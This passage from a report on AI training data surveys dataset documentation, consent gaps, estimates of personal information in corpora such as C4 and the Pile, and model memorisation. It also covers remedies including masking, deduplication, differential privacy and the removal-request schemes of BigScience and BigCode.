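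The datasheet is less thorough about people other than the books' authors. Bandy and Vincent answered that the dataset relates to people because each book has an author, and they rewrote the questions on notice and consent to refer to "the authors". This does little harm with romance and fantasy novels, but the Pile's table of consent has the same gap. They also called much of their analysis surface-level and wrote that it had not fully addressed the documentation debt for 7,185 books.

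Nobody could have read C4 in the same way, so Dodge and colleagues used software to document its sources, its text and what the filters had removed. They found that the list of obscene words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, which no description of the finished corpus could have shown. A later group extended the approach to several other corpora, including the Pile, and added searches for personal information, according to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025). This sort of documentation describes the corpus in aggregate. It can show how many pages came from a newspaper, but it isn't a substitute for the newspaper's agreement to their use.

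EleutherAI documented its own corpus, which is easier than reconstructing someone else's decisions. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao published *Datasheet for the Pile* in 2022, about a year after the Pile paper and its table of consent. The datasheet covers all 22 sources, which include the team's own scrapes, scrapes by third parties, and text that its owners supplied. A developer who objects to Books3 can use the datasheet to leave it out, because Books3 is a separate, named component.

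### A checklist for researchers and a model from archives

A datasheet describes a dataset for its potential users. Rogers and colleagues proposed a checklist in which researchers would justify their use of data to reviewers and readers. Researchers would complete it voluntarily and attach it to their papers as an appendix.

Under Rogers and colleagues' checklist, researchers presenting a new dataset would tick one of three legal grounds: the data is in the public domain and licensed for research, its creators or copyright holders have consented, or the researchers explain why they may use it without consent. They would then describe how they collected and filtered the data, attach a data statement, and confirm that it contains no legally protected information, such as sexual orientation or political views, unless an exception applies. If a web search could still identify the people quoted,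 they should discuss how somebody might misuse the data. They should also record whether an ethics board had approved the work. Rogers and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 0.8% of language-technology studies since 2006 had sought such approval.

The checklist has a useful rule against building commercial products from text that researchers obtained on the condition that they use it only for research. Rogers and colleagues call a licence that allows such products a loophole. People who reuse an old dataset would also have to discuss whether their purpose is compatible with the original one, which would be difficult for anyone training a chatbot on BookCorpus.

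The checklist is less demanding about consent than datasheets are. Under its wording, "creators or copyright holders", a publisher's permission is interchangeable with a writer's consent, and neither comes from the person described. It also lets researchers proceed without consent, which is realistic because some research in the public interest could not happen otherwise, but Rogers and colleagues leave open which justifications should count. They acknowledge that crawled data, old datasets and consent all need more legal thought. The checklist does add a written reason that other people can criticise.

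Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued in *Lessons from Archives* (2020) that forms alone were not enough. Archivists have collected other people's papers for centuries and have developed procedures for consent, privacy and deciding what to collect. An archive typically has a written mission, a policy on what it will accept, and professional staff who apply both. Jo and Gebru wanted data collection to become a similar specialism within machine learning. BigScience, a large research project, later took a similar approach by cataloguing sources before it assembled its corpus.

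The comparison most helps people in Marian Holt's position, because archives are full of letters about third parties who never consented. Archivists often close such files for decades or let readers see them only under supervision. A dataset maker can similarly restrict downloads, as the early corpus builders did. But once a company has trained a model on the text and released it to the public, no one can supervise access the way an archivist does.

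### How many makers fill in the forms

The site Hugging Face gives everyone who uploads a dataset a template for describing it, called a dataset card. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) checked all 6,758 datasets on the site in July 2022 and found that about 72% had no card or an empty one. Of the 321 completed cards they read, two-thirds had something in the section describing the dataset, but only 17% had anything in the section on its creation, which covers where the data came from and what personal information it contains.

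Eight months later, the site had 24,065 datasets, and Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* that 30.9% of them had a card with some content. The rate had hardly changed, but there were nearly four times as many cards. The datasets with cards accounted for 95% of all downloads, so users were much more likely to have documentation than the 30.9% figure suggests. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

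The 86% figure is weak evidence of thorough documentation. Yang and colleagues used software to check whether each section had any content, so a card could pass with the part about personal information left blank. The template also has no heading for consent, so a maker could complete every part without mentioning whether anyone had agreed.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025, first published in 2023) did look for information about consent. The study covered the download pages of the 25 most popular datasets from each of four repositories. Of the 100 datasets, 38 were about people. Two of the 38 had information about consent, and one described how sensitive the data was. None of the 100 had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it, but 92% described what the entries were, which a user needs to know to run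 any experiment. Some of the missing information may be in academic papers that Rondina and colleagues deliberately did not read, but most users would look on the download page.

They also found that dataset makers mostly provide the information a repository's form requires. Every dataset on OpenML and on the University of California, Irvine repository had a licence, because both sites have a field for it, compared with 48% of those on Hugging Face. Adding a heading for consent would therefore probably lead many more makers to say whether they obtained it, although most makers of scraped datasets should answer that they did not.

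Conferences can demand more documentation than a website can, because researchers want to publish at them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a section for dataset papers in 2021 and encourages authors to attach documentation. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 of these papers with articles in data journals, which exist to describe datasets. It found that 58% of the conference papers discussed social concerns, compared with 12% of the journal articles. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that by 2025, 426 of the 497 papers in the NeurIPS section came with a description in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. That figure shows that the files were available to download, but not what they contained about people. Software can also produce much of such a file without the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

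The clearest comparison between ways of collecting data comes from voice datasets. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, checked the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices for 143 items. Only a few documented consent or privacy. Makers who had recorded people directly or recruited them online were more likely to mention these than makers who had scraped their material, and the scraped datasets were the largest. This fits the history of text corpora, though the difference is partly because makers who used consent forms had a consent process to report.

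These studies also differ over what counts as documenting consent. Rondina and colleagues gave a dataset credit if a reader could find the information, so the word "None" in the BookCorpus datasheet would earn full marks. Hutiri and colleagues checked whether the documentation mentions that people consented, so "None" would earn nothing, the same as not mentioning consent at all. They warn that even a positive answer describes only the documentation. Finding out whether people really agreed would require examining what they were told and whether they were free to refuse.

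### What AI companies disclose

Most of these datasets are free to download, but the largest training sets belong to companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable downloadable models came with the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

The broadest comparison is a yearly index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, based on the main model each offered in May 2025. Twelve items concern how the company acquired its data, including its largest public, licensed and synthetic sources. Another five concern the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect it or could recreate it.

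| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the averages would be 25% and 8%. The average for all 100 items fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this overstates the decline because only nine items stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the index added some secretive companies. Some of the decline was real, since Wan and colleagues found companies that had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

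Copyright lawsuits may discourage companies from describing their training data. IBM has published this information and still sells models, but its example doesn't fully answer the concern that disclosure hurts a company's competitive position. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, far less than the largest developers spend. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a summary of the contents still hides the practices and reasons behind them.

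None of the 17 data items in the index covers whether the people in crawled text agreed to its use. The closest one covers the name of the company's crawler and how to opt out of it. A company could therefore score 100% without asking anyone for consent, and Marian Holt would learn from its answers only how the forum's owner might have opted out.

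## How much personal information crawled corpora hold and models repeat

Anyone can download C4 and the Pile, so researchers have been able to search them for personal information without help from Google or EleutherAI. Subramani and colleagues did this in 2023. Before applying their four risk levels, they sorted personal information into six classes:

- characteristics that people have from birth, such as nationality or caste
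- statuses that people acquire during life, such as immunisation status
- membership of social groups, such as a softball team
- strings of characters that identify someone, such as a phone number
- records, such as a health or financial file
- details of a situation, such as a date or a GPS location

They searched only for identifying strings, which they took to include names. A card number or email address can identify one person for years and usually follows a fixed format that software can look for. A neighbour's remark about Marian Holt's illness has no such format, and it fits the six classes poorly because it is hardly a health record.

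The team searched with regular expressions and with Presidio. Regular expressions are hand-written patterns. A pattern for email addresses, for example, matches a run of characters followed by an @ sign and a domain such as "yahoo.com". Presidio is a free Microsoft tool that combines patterns with machine-learning models trained on labelled text, so it can also identify "Marian Holt" as a name.

The team then read the 100 documents in C4 with the most detections, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers with full names. Eight were American voter lists with names, addresses and voter identification numbers, and five were logs of bank transactions that gave the account number but not the holder's name. Another eight listed companies' IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on a network), and five were family trees. In the other 43, the software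 had wrongly flagged product codes, map coordinates and similar numbers as personal information.

Subramani and colleagues concluded that over half of the 100 documents held extensive sensitive information. This is a slight overstatement, because eight of the documents they counted contained company IP addresses, which reveal little about any person. Without those eight, the total is 49. Even so, the 31 phone lists alone could cover more than 10,000 people.

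### Eighteen million phone numbers

Most personal information in C4 is more scattered. About 98% of the documents with any detections had six or fewer. To estimate how many detections were real, the team checked a random sample of 200 for each type of information and each method, then multiplied the total number of detections by the precision, the share that were correct. For phone numbers, this gives 19,592,273 × 0.955, or about 18.7 million.

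| Type | Presidio's detections in C4 | Precision | Estimate from Presidio | Estimate from patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 19,592,273 | 95.5% | 18.7 million | 15.1 million |
| Email addresses | 9,056,833 | 99% | 9.0 million | 6.5 million |
| IP addresses | 1,890,090 | 26% | 491,000 | 549,000 |
| International bank account numbers | 4,777 | 98.5% | 4,700 | 4,000 |
| Credit card numbers | 61,405 | 2.5% | 1,500 | 1,700 |
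| US social security numbers | 2,352,339 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Names | 1,444,683,066 | 52% | 751 million | no pattern |

The correction matters most for card numbers. The patterns flagged 344,771, more than five times as many as Presidio, but after false positives are removed the two estimates are nearly equal, though still rough. Only five of the 200 detections sampled from Presidio were real card numbers, so the number of real ones among all its detections could plausibly be anywhere from 500 to 3,500.

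The estimate of zero social security numbers in C4 is certainly wrong, because the team had come across a page in it that listed the social security numbers of dead people with their full names and locations. If 1.5% of Presidio's detections were real, C4 would contain about 35,000 of these numbers, but a sample of 200 detections would still have a one-in-twenty chance of including no real ones.

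Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora with their own patterns. They estimated that C4 contains 19.7 million phone numbers and 7.6 million email addresses, close to the earlier figures. The English part of mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, had the largest totals, with 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, or about one phone number per document.

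None of these totals separates a plumber's business number from a private one, so they overstate how many people have a reason to object. Some of the phone numbers in C4 come from a reverse lookup site, which has a nearly identical page for each number. People usually use such a site to find out whose number it is, so a listing there differs from a shop advertising its own number.

A number also reveals more when a name is next to it. Subramani and colleagues checked the 200 characters on either side of each detection in C4 and found another type of personal information near almost 2.5% of them, often a name beside a number or address. That is some 37 million of about 1.5 billion detections, though many of the supposed names were false alarms.

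### What the searches missed

Precision does not measure how many items a search missed. Suppose software flags 100 strings as phone numbers and 95 of them are. Its precision is 95% whether the corpus contains 95 phone numbers or 95,000. Subramani and colleagues could not measure the misses because they had no random sample of whole documents in which someone had marked every piece of personal information.

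Two estimates of how many phone numbers the Pile contains differ by a factor of more than 100. Elazar and colleagues estimated 38 million. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) used stricter search patterns, which reject impossible area codes and numbers near words such as "ISBN", and estimated about 307,000 North American phone numbers. When they checked the older patterns' matches by hand, almost none were real phone numbers, although Elazar and colleagues had judged 65% of their own matches to be real.

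In 2023, Presidio found 23 million candidate phone numbers in the Pile, but nobody checked them. Stricter patterns produced only about 1.4 million candidates. False alarms could explain the gap, because the Pile contains a great deal of computer code and scientific text, where ten-digit numbers are common. For example, 2147483647, the largest value that a standard type of computer variable can hold, begins with the Dallas area code. But the stricter patterns may also have missed millions of real phone numbers. The email estimates are much closer together, at 12.6 million and 19.8 million, because an @ sign is harder to mistake for something else.

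Pattern matching cannot reliably find descriptions of a person's illness. One neighbour may write that Marian Holt "has started chemotherapy again" and another that she is "back on the ward". A pattern that matches "chemotherapy" would find the first remark but miss the second, and it would also match hospital leaflets about the treatment.

Software that classifies text by meaning does better, though by less than one might hope. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) looked for information that Japanese law specially protects, including medical history, disability and criminal record. They took 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl and found people's names in 1.06 million of them. One small language model flagged 9,220 of the texts with names as containing protected information, and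 another flagged 72,262.

The team kept 2,373 texts on which both models agreed, and a larger model confirmed 1,216 of them, including 377 about a named person's medical history and 316 about a disability. These are only the clearest cases, so they can't be used to measure how common such information is, but the team's hand checks allow a rough estimate. Of 100 texts checked from the 72,262 that the less cautious model had flagged, 11 were flagged correctly. The same share of all 72,262 would be about 8,000 texts, or one in every 330. At that rate, the whole corpus of 184 million texts would contain more than half a million that connect a named person with an illness, a conviction or something similar.

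The estimate rests on 11 texts, so it could easily be off by nearly a factor of two. It is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out whatever the model missed and anyone a text identifies without naming them. Some of the people are presumably public figures, such as politicians on trial.

Minamoto and colleagues explain that the task is difficult because the name and the sensitive detail are often far apart in a text, and the software has to work out whether they belong together. On the forum, the first post might name Marian Holt and the sixth reply might mention a hospital without saying whose stay it was. The team also trained faster software to recognise the same three kinds of information. On ordinary web text, the fastest versions were right about fewer than a third of the texts they flagged. Most of the texts they wrongly flagged discussed medicine, disability or crime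 in general. The large model was right about 70% of the time.

### Résumés and children's faces

Some personal information is in pictures, where a text search cannot find it. CommonPool is a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images for training image models, and its makers took the image URLs from Common Crawl's archive. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, used software to read any words in the pictures, and then checked likely examples by eye.

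A search for words such as "résumé" found 3,634 images, of which 805 showed what looked like a real person's résumé or cover letter. The team confirmed 168 by matching at least three details to a public source, such as a LinkedIn profile. The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so this implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such images in the full dataset. That is a minimum, because many real people have no public profile to match. Scaling up all 805 apparent résumés and cover letters would give about 800,000.

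Some résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or background check results. Others gave the birth dates of the applicant's children or contact details for referees. Applicants who put their résumés online chose to share them, at least with employers, but the children and referees may have had no choice.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by using software to find and blur faces. In a sample of 100,000 images, Hong and colleagues found 854 with a human face where the software had detected none, which implies 100 to 119 million such images in the full dataset. Most of these faces covered an area smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, so a stranger would have trouble recognising them. Others were clear, and 48 of the 854 images showed children.

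The audit also found passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Pictures like this often came from news sites or blogs. The parents may have agreed to an article, but they probably didn't agree to the picture being used as training data.

CommonPool is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. This gives people some control, since deleting a picture from a website stops later users from downloading it. By April 2025, 21.4% of the images in the sample could no longer be downloaded, in some cases because websites were blocking the download software. But their captions were still in the list, along with any names in them.

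### What models repeat

People who never download a corpus may still see its contents, because a model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this memorisation between 2019 and 2021. Subramani and colleagues list email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses among the details that researchers had recovered from trained models, including GPT-2. In 2023, Carlini and several of the same colleagues also recovered personal information from ChatGPT. A 2021 attempt to recover such information from a model trained on hospital notes mostly failed.

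Those experiments proved that models can repeat personal information, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers need a model whose training text they can search. Subramani, Ghate and Diab used Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They took 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers that they had checked by hand, gave each model the text that preceded each item in the original document, and recorded whether the model reproduced the item exactly.

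| Type | Items | Smallest model tested (160 million parameters) | Largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 142 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| All items | 483 | 2.7% | 13.6% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a model with more of them has more room to retain details. The largest model repeated 66 of the 483 items exactly, or about 14%, which is a high rate for a test of ordinary training text. Because the team deliberately sampled from five different kinds of source, this rate can't be applied to all such items in the Pile. The test also assumes that the user already has the text preceding each item, and someone who has that text can often find the original page.

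Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that memory explains most cases in which models reproduce personal information. In their tests of three models trained on mC4, across 32 languages, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given the text that preceded them. In the successful cases, that text usually revealed most of the answer. It might contain the person's name and employer, from which anyone could guess an address of the form "firstname.lastname", or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit.

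Among cases where the text offered few such clues, the success rate was nearly zero in every language. Asking the models for a named person's email address worked in about 0.06% of attempts, and asking for a phone number hardly ever worked.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Subramani, Ghate and Diab did not separate guesses from memorized text, so some of their 66 items were probably guesses. The training data also differed. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, partly because its makers repeated the sources they valued most, while the English part of mC4 has very few duplicates. Training on the Pile would therefore expose a model to many addresses several times.

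Whether a model memorized an email address or guessed it affects the remedy, even if it makes no difference to the address's owner. Deleting the address from the corpus will not stop a model from guessing it. The distinction may also matter in law, because regulators have had to decide whether a trained model itself counts as personal data.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what eight models would say about people from their names. For everyday users, GPT-4o got each of 11 features right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour and languages. Guessing probably explains much of this result too, since a person who had never heard of the user could do fairly well on those three features from the name alone. Nevertheless, 72% of participants wanted control over what models associated with their names.

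A diagnosis, by contrast, can't be inferred from a name, so a model that correctly stated that "Marian Holt" is having chemotherapy would almost certainly have learned it from a text. Neither of the studies that compared models with their training text tested illnesses. Their low rates for phone numbers are somewhat reassuring, but a short sentence about an illness may be easier to retain than a string of arbitrary digits.

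### Fewer copies and larger corpora

Repetition makes memorisation more likely. The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained pairs of models on the same web text but added book passages, invented biographies and other material to one of each pair. The researchers chose at random whether each text they added would appear 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and they used corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

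How well a model memorized a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. When a password appeared once, the model trained on the smaller corpus memorized it better than the model trained on the larger one. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text.

Dilution can lower the risk that a model repeats a single post, but it is a weak argument for collecting more of the web. It works only if the additional text does not contain more copies of the post. A crawl that is five times as large because it covers more years may include five copies of the same forum page, which leaves that page's share of the data unchanged. The larger crawl will also contain information about more people, so the number whose details a model repeats could rise even if each person's risk is smaller.

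Removing duplicates is a better remedy because it reduces the number of copies without adding other people's information. Most developers already do it to save computing power and improve their models. However, the usual software compares documents or sentences, not facts. C4 contains no exact duplicates, but many of its pages differ only in a phone number or a few words. If three neighbours each wrote about Marian Holt's chemotherapy in their own words, all three posts would remain in the corpus.

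Wei and colleagues found that models can forget sensitive text that appears only early in training, and suggested putting such text first. But a developer who could identify the sensitive text well enough to move it could remove it instead.

### Masking names and numbers

Masking replaces a detail with a placeholder, so that an email address becomes "email" in brackets. Subramani and colleagues recommend it, and makers of recent corpora have adopted it, mainly for details that patterns can find. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian-built model, the makers of the web corpus FineWeb-2 mask email addresses and public IP addresses but warn that names and phone numbers may remain. Dolma, another open corpus, also relies on patterns. The makers of Common Corpus used Presidio with additional patterns.

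The neighbour's post about Marian Holt contains no email address, IP address or phone number, so FineWeb-2's masking would leave it unchanged. Masking her name would help a good deal. Readers would still learn that somebody at number 12 was having chemotherapy, but only people who knew the street could tell who it was.

But masking every name would badly damage the training data. With a precision of 52%, Presidio would replace about 690 million words and phrases in C4 that are not names. It would also remove the names of authors, scientists and politicians, so a model trained on the result would not learn who wrote *Hamlet*. Developers want to mask private people's names only where the text reveals something sensitive, which raises the same problem that Minamoto and colleagues were trying to solve.

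Rewriting training text can remove personal details from it. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a project to train medical language software on web pages. The project had a language model rephrase the pages, replacing personal details with invented ones and keeping the medical content. But it also trained on the original pages without replacing the personal details, on the grounds that those pages were already publicly accessible.

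Whether better detection would take too long seems to depend on the developer's budget. Developers often say that it would, and Subramani, Ghate and Diab call tools such as Presidio "infeasibly slow" for whole pretraining corpora. In Japan, Minamoto and colleagues estimated that a moderately accurate program would need more than a month on eight GPUs to process 184 million texts, or about 6,000 GPU-hours. At the same speed, the 29 billion documents of HPLT 3.0 would take around 900,000 GPU-hours. A university could not easily afford that, but training a leading model takes millions of GPU-hours. Accuracy is the more serious obstacle, since only about half of the texts the program flagged contained the information it was meant to detect.

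Minamoto and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to run fast software over everything and a slower, better model over whatever that software flags. Their fastest program could do the first pass in a day on eight ordinary processor cores. This approach would still miss any text that the fast software failed to flag.

### Deleting one person's records

Someone who finds their details in a corpus may ask its makers to delete them. If a company has already trained a model on the corpus, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without those records, but this is too expensive for each request. Researchers have proposed cheaper ways to make a model "unlearn" particular records, but they still judge these methods against retraining.

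Even retraining a model without some people's personal information can expose other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) further trained finished models such as GPT-2 on encyclopedia articles into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus. Each address appeared only once. The team then prompted the models with thousands of random snippets of web text and counted the addresses that came out. When they removed some people's addresses and trained again, the models produced other people's addresses that they had not produced before.

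Adding people had a larger effect, in some settings making the models up to 7.5 times as likely to produce addresses that were already in the training data. Some addresses that the models did not produce at first appeared later, after training on similar text. These accounted for up to a third of the addresses the team recovered. Names were the main cause. Of 177 addresses that appeared late, all but ten stopped appearing once the team removed later text containing the same names. Training on emails from other Johns could therefore make John McCarthy's address easier to extract. This also makes it risky to rely on a model forgetting its early training data.

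These experiments used fairly small models and additional training on a small dataset, so the effects may be weaker with a corpus of trillions of tokens. A person who requests deletion is still better protected afterwards, so the results are no reason to refuse. But a developer who checks only that this person's details are gone could overlook somebody else's. The results are also a reason to remove everyone's addresses at once rather than wait for individual requests. Subramani, Ghate and Diab take the results as evidence that better filtering protects even people whose details the filter misses, because the model then has fewer similar details to learn from.

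### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy takes another approach: it limits how much any single record can affect the model, so nobody has to find the sensitive ones. Imagine that a developer trains a model on a dataset D, which includes the post about Marian Holt, and on a dataset D′, which is the same except that the post is missing. Training involves chance, so each dataset could lead to many different models. The training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

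Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. Let S be all the models that would reveal her illness. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.1 means that including the post can raise the probability of getting such a model by at most 11%. With an ε of 1, the probability could be 2.7 times as high, and with an ε of 8 nearly 3,000 times, which is hardly a promise at all.

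To train a model with differential privacy, developers usually limit how far each document can shift the model's parameters at each training step, then add random noise to hide the document's remaining influence. Applying the limit to each document separately takes more computing power, and the noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts. A method that prevents a model from learning one woman's diagnosis from one post will also prevent it from learning about an obscure moth from the only page that describes it. Developers can recover some accuracy by choosing a larger value for the privacy parameter, ε, but that weakens the protection.

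The promise also depends on what counts as a record. If each document is a record and ten documents mention Marian Holt's illness, the factor for all ten is e^(10ε). With an ε of 1, that is about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for one document. Brown and colleagues raised this objection with their example of Alice's divorce, which several people discuss in separate messages. A developer could treat all the text about one person as a single record, but would first have to find all of it.

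Differentially private training has reduced leaks of personal information but not eliminated them. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues, which found that models still disclosed some personal information after either masking or differentially private training. Differentially private training also protects only the model, so anyone who downloads the corpus can still read any personal information in it.

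## Large corpora built with open licences, agreements or removal on request, 2022 to 2026

Writing to everybody in a corpus as large as C4 would be too expensive, but a team can still choose its sources, ask the organisations that hold them for permission, and remove what people object to. BigScience, a year-long research project that began in May 2021, tried to do all of this for a model as large as GPT-3. It started with Hugging Face and French language researchers and grew to more than a thousand volunteers. They built a corpus called ROOTS and used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

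### A catalogue before a corpus

The volunteers described sources before anybody collected text from them. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) describes the online form in which they entered each source's languages, region and licence, and the contact details of its custodian, the person or organisation that owns or manages it. Volunteers also estimated how likely the source was to contain names, identifying numbers, or sensitive details such as health and religion. Their instructions were to assume that it did unless they had a very good reason to think otherwise, such as the source being fiction.

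By mid-December 2021, the catalogue had 192 entries. Volunteers had marked only 25 of these sources as free of personal information and had entered no licence details for 71. Some said that licences and custodians were hard to find. The catalogue later grew to 252 sources. At an hour each, one person could document them all in about six weeks, but could not do the same for the 598 million documents in ROOTS. However, each entry describes a whole newspaper or website, so it could include a note that a neighbourhood forum probably contains health information, but not that one of the posts is about Marian Holt.

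BigScience also listed "autonomy, consent and contestation" among its values. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, define this as people's right to "meaningfully control the inclusion of their language data in public resources". They planned a chain of agreements to put this into practice. A provider, such as a newspaper, would give text to a host and state what others could use it for. The host would pass those limits on to model developers. A central organisation would bring providers, hosts and developers together with rights holders, lawyers and advocacy groups.

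Anyone who found their private information in a host's data, included without their explicit consent, could have it removed. Hosts would not allow free downloads, and developers might have to replace their copies with fresh ones after a fixed time, so that removals reached developers too. This is the only plan of its kind that gives Marian Holt a claim of her own, since she could object without owning any copyright, though she would still have to discover the post first.

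*BLOOM* (2022) reports that the team did not manage to set up the full organisation before training began. The team did ask some providers for explicit permission, including the French newspaper Le Monde and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. Asking providers for permission, as the British National Corpus did in 1991, therefore still works for a very large corpus, but it still leaves out the people in the articles. The team also kept its 498 component datasets separate until late in the process. After considering licences, privacy risks and agreements, it judged that it could distribute 223 of them.

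### How much of ROOTS came from crawls

ROOTS contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the text came from sources that volunteers had selected and documented, and 38% from OSCAR, a cleaned version of Common Crawl.

The crawled share was higher than 38%, because some of the selected sources also contained crawled text. They included WuDao, a Chinese web corpus that makes up a significant part of the Chinese text, and several hundred websites whose pages the team took from Common Crawl's archive. Volunteers had picked each of these websites by name, which no one did for C4, but picking a site did not amount to getting its owner's permission.

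Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for adding OSCAR. Earlier models had relied on Common Crawl, so leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. The team was also about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time. That shortage depended on the size of the model. The team could have trained a smaller model on the rest of ROOTS, which held about a terabyte of text, more than the Pile.

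They admit that this use of Common Crawl conflicted with their values of consent and privacy, and that crawling makes it "next to impossible to identify individual contributors and ask for their consent". They masked email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses and long numbers in the OSCAR part, but did not mask names.

Marian Holt would have had a better chance of finding the thread about her in ROOTS than in most corpora, because Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) built a search engine for the whole corpus, described in *The ROOTS Search Tool*. It displays short extracts, and anyone can look up their own name and flag a result that infringes their privacy or copyright. But Piktus and colleagues say the arrangements for handling data operated only while the workshop lasted, and the flags were mainly meant for future research. BLOOM had also finished training by the time the paper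 came out.

### Code that its authors had licensed

In 2022, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode, a similar project for models that write computer code. Permission to reuse code is easier to check than permission to reuse web text, because many programmers attach a licence stating how others may reuse their work, and software can detect these licences. Most of this code is on GitHub, a site where programmers publish projects in folders called repositories.

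Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, describe how the project downloaded 137 million repositories and kept only files with a permissive licence, meaning one that puts few conditions on reuse. They left out "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute a modified program to share it on the same terms, because supporters of those licences had objected strongly to training. (ROOTS had done the opposite by accident: a bug left it with nothing but GPL code from GitHub.)

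The rule reduced 29.6 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages to 3.1 terabytes, which was still more than three times the size of the next-largest public code dataset. The software found no licence in 82% of the repositories, and BigCode excluded those programmers' code as if they had refused. The rule was therefore a kind of opt-in, and it worked for millions of projects because their owners had already chosen open licences.

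Many developers chose their licences before code-writing models existed, so they had not specifically decided whether BigCode could use their code to train one. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the operating system NixOS objected to having their work in the dataset. Another user replied that the project's MIT licence lets anyone use the code "without restriction", and that people who dislike some uses should choose a stricter licence. The reply is a good argument about copyright but a weaker one about autonomy, because people can't rule out a use they haven't thought of.

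Even on copyright, the project's practice only partly matched the licences. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) write in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that the project kept only code under licences without an attribution clause, because a model can't reliably credit the code it learned from. But the MIT licence, by far the most common that Kocetkov and colleagues detected, requires copies to include the copyright notice. Kocetkov and colleagues also kept a file if any repository containing it had a permissive licence, so a programmer could in effect release someone else's code by copying it into their own permissively licensed project.

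To find personal information in code, BigCode paid 1,399 crowdworkers in 35 countries a total of $39,000 to label 12,000 files, accepting the risk of exposure that Subramani and colleagues had avoided. It then trained a detector on the 22,950 items that the workers found. The detector scored 90% on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses, and BigCode used it to mask names, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords and access keys. *StarCoder* (2023) explains that the workers labelled names in licence notices separately because authors usually put them there voluntarily.

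The second version of the dataset also included discussion threads. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the team replaced the participants' usernames, but not the usernames of people the participants only mentioned.

### Requests for removal

BigCode let programmers check online whether the dataset contained their repositories and, if so, ask for removal in two clicks. Only a repository's owner could make the request. The NixOS contributor's work was in an organisation's repository, so they had to ask the organisation to apply.

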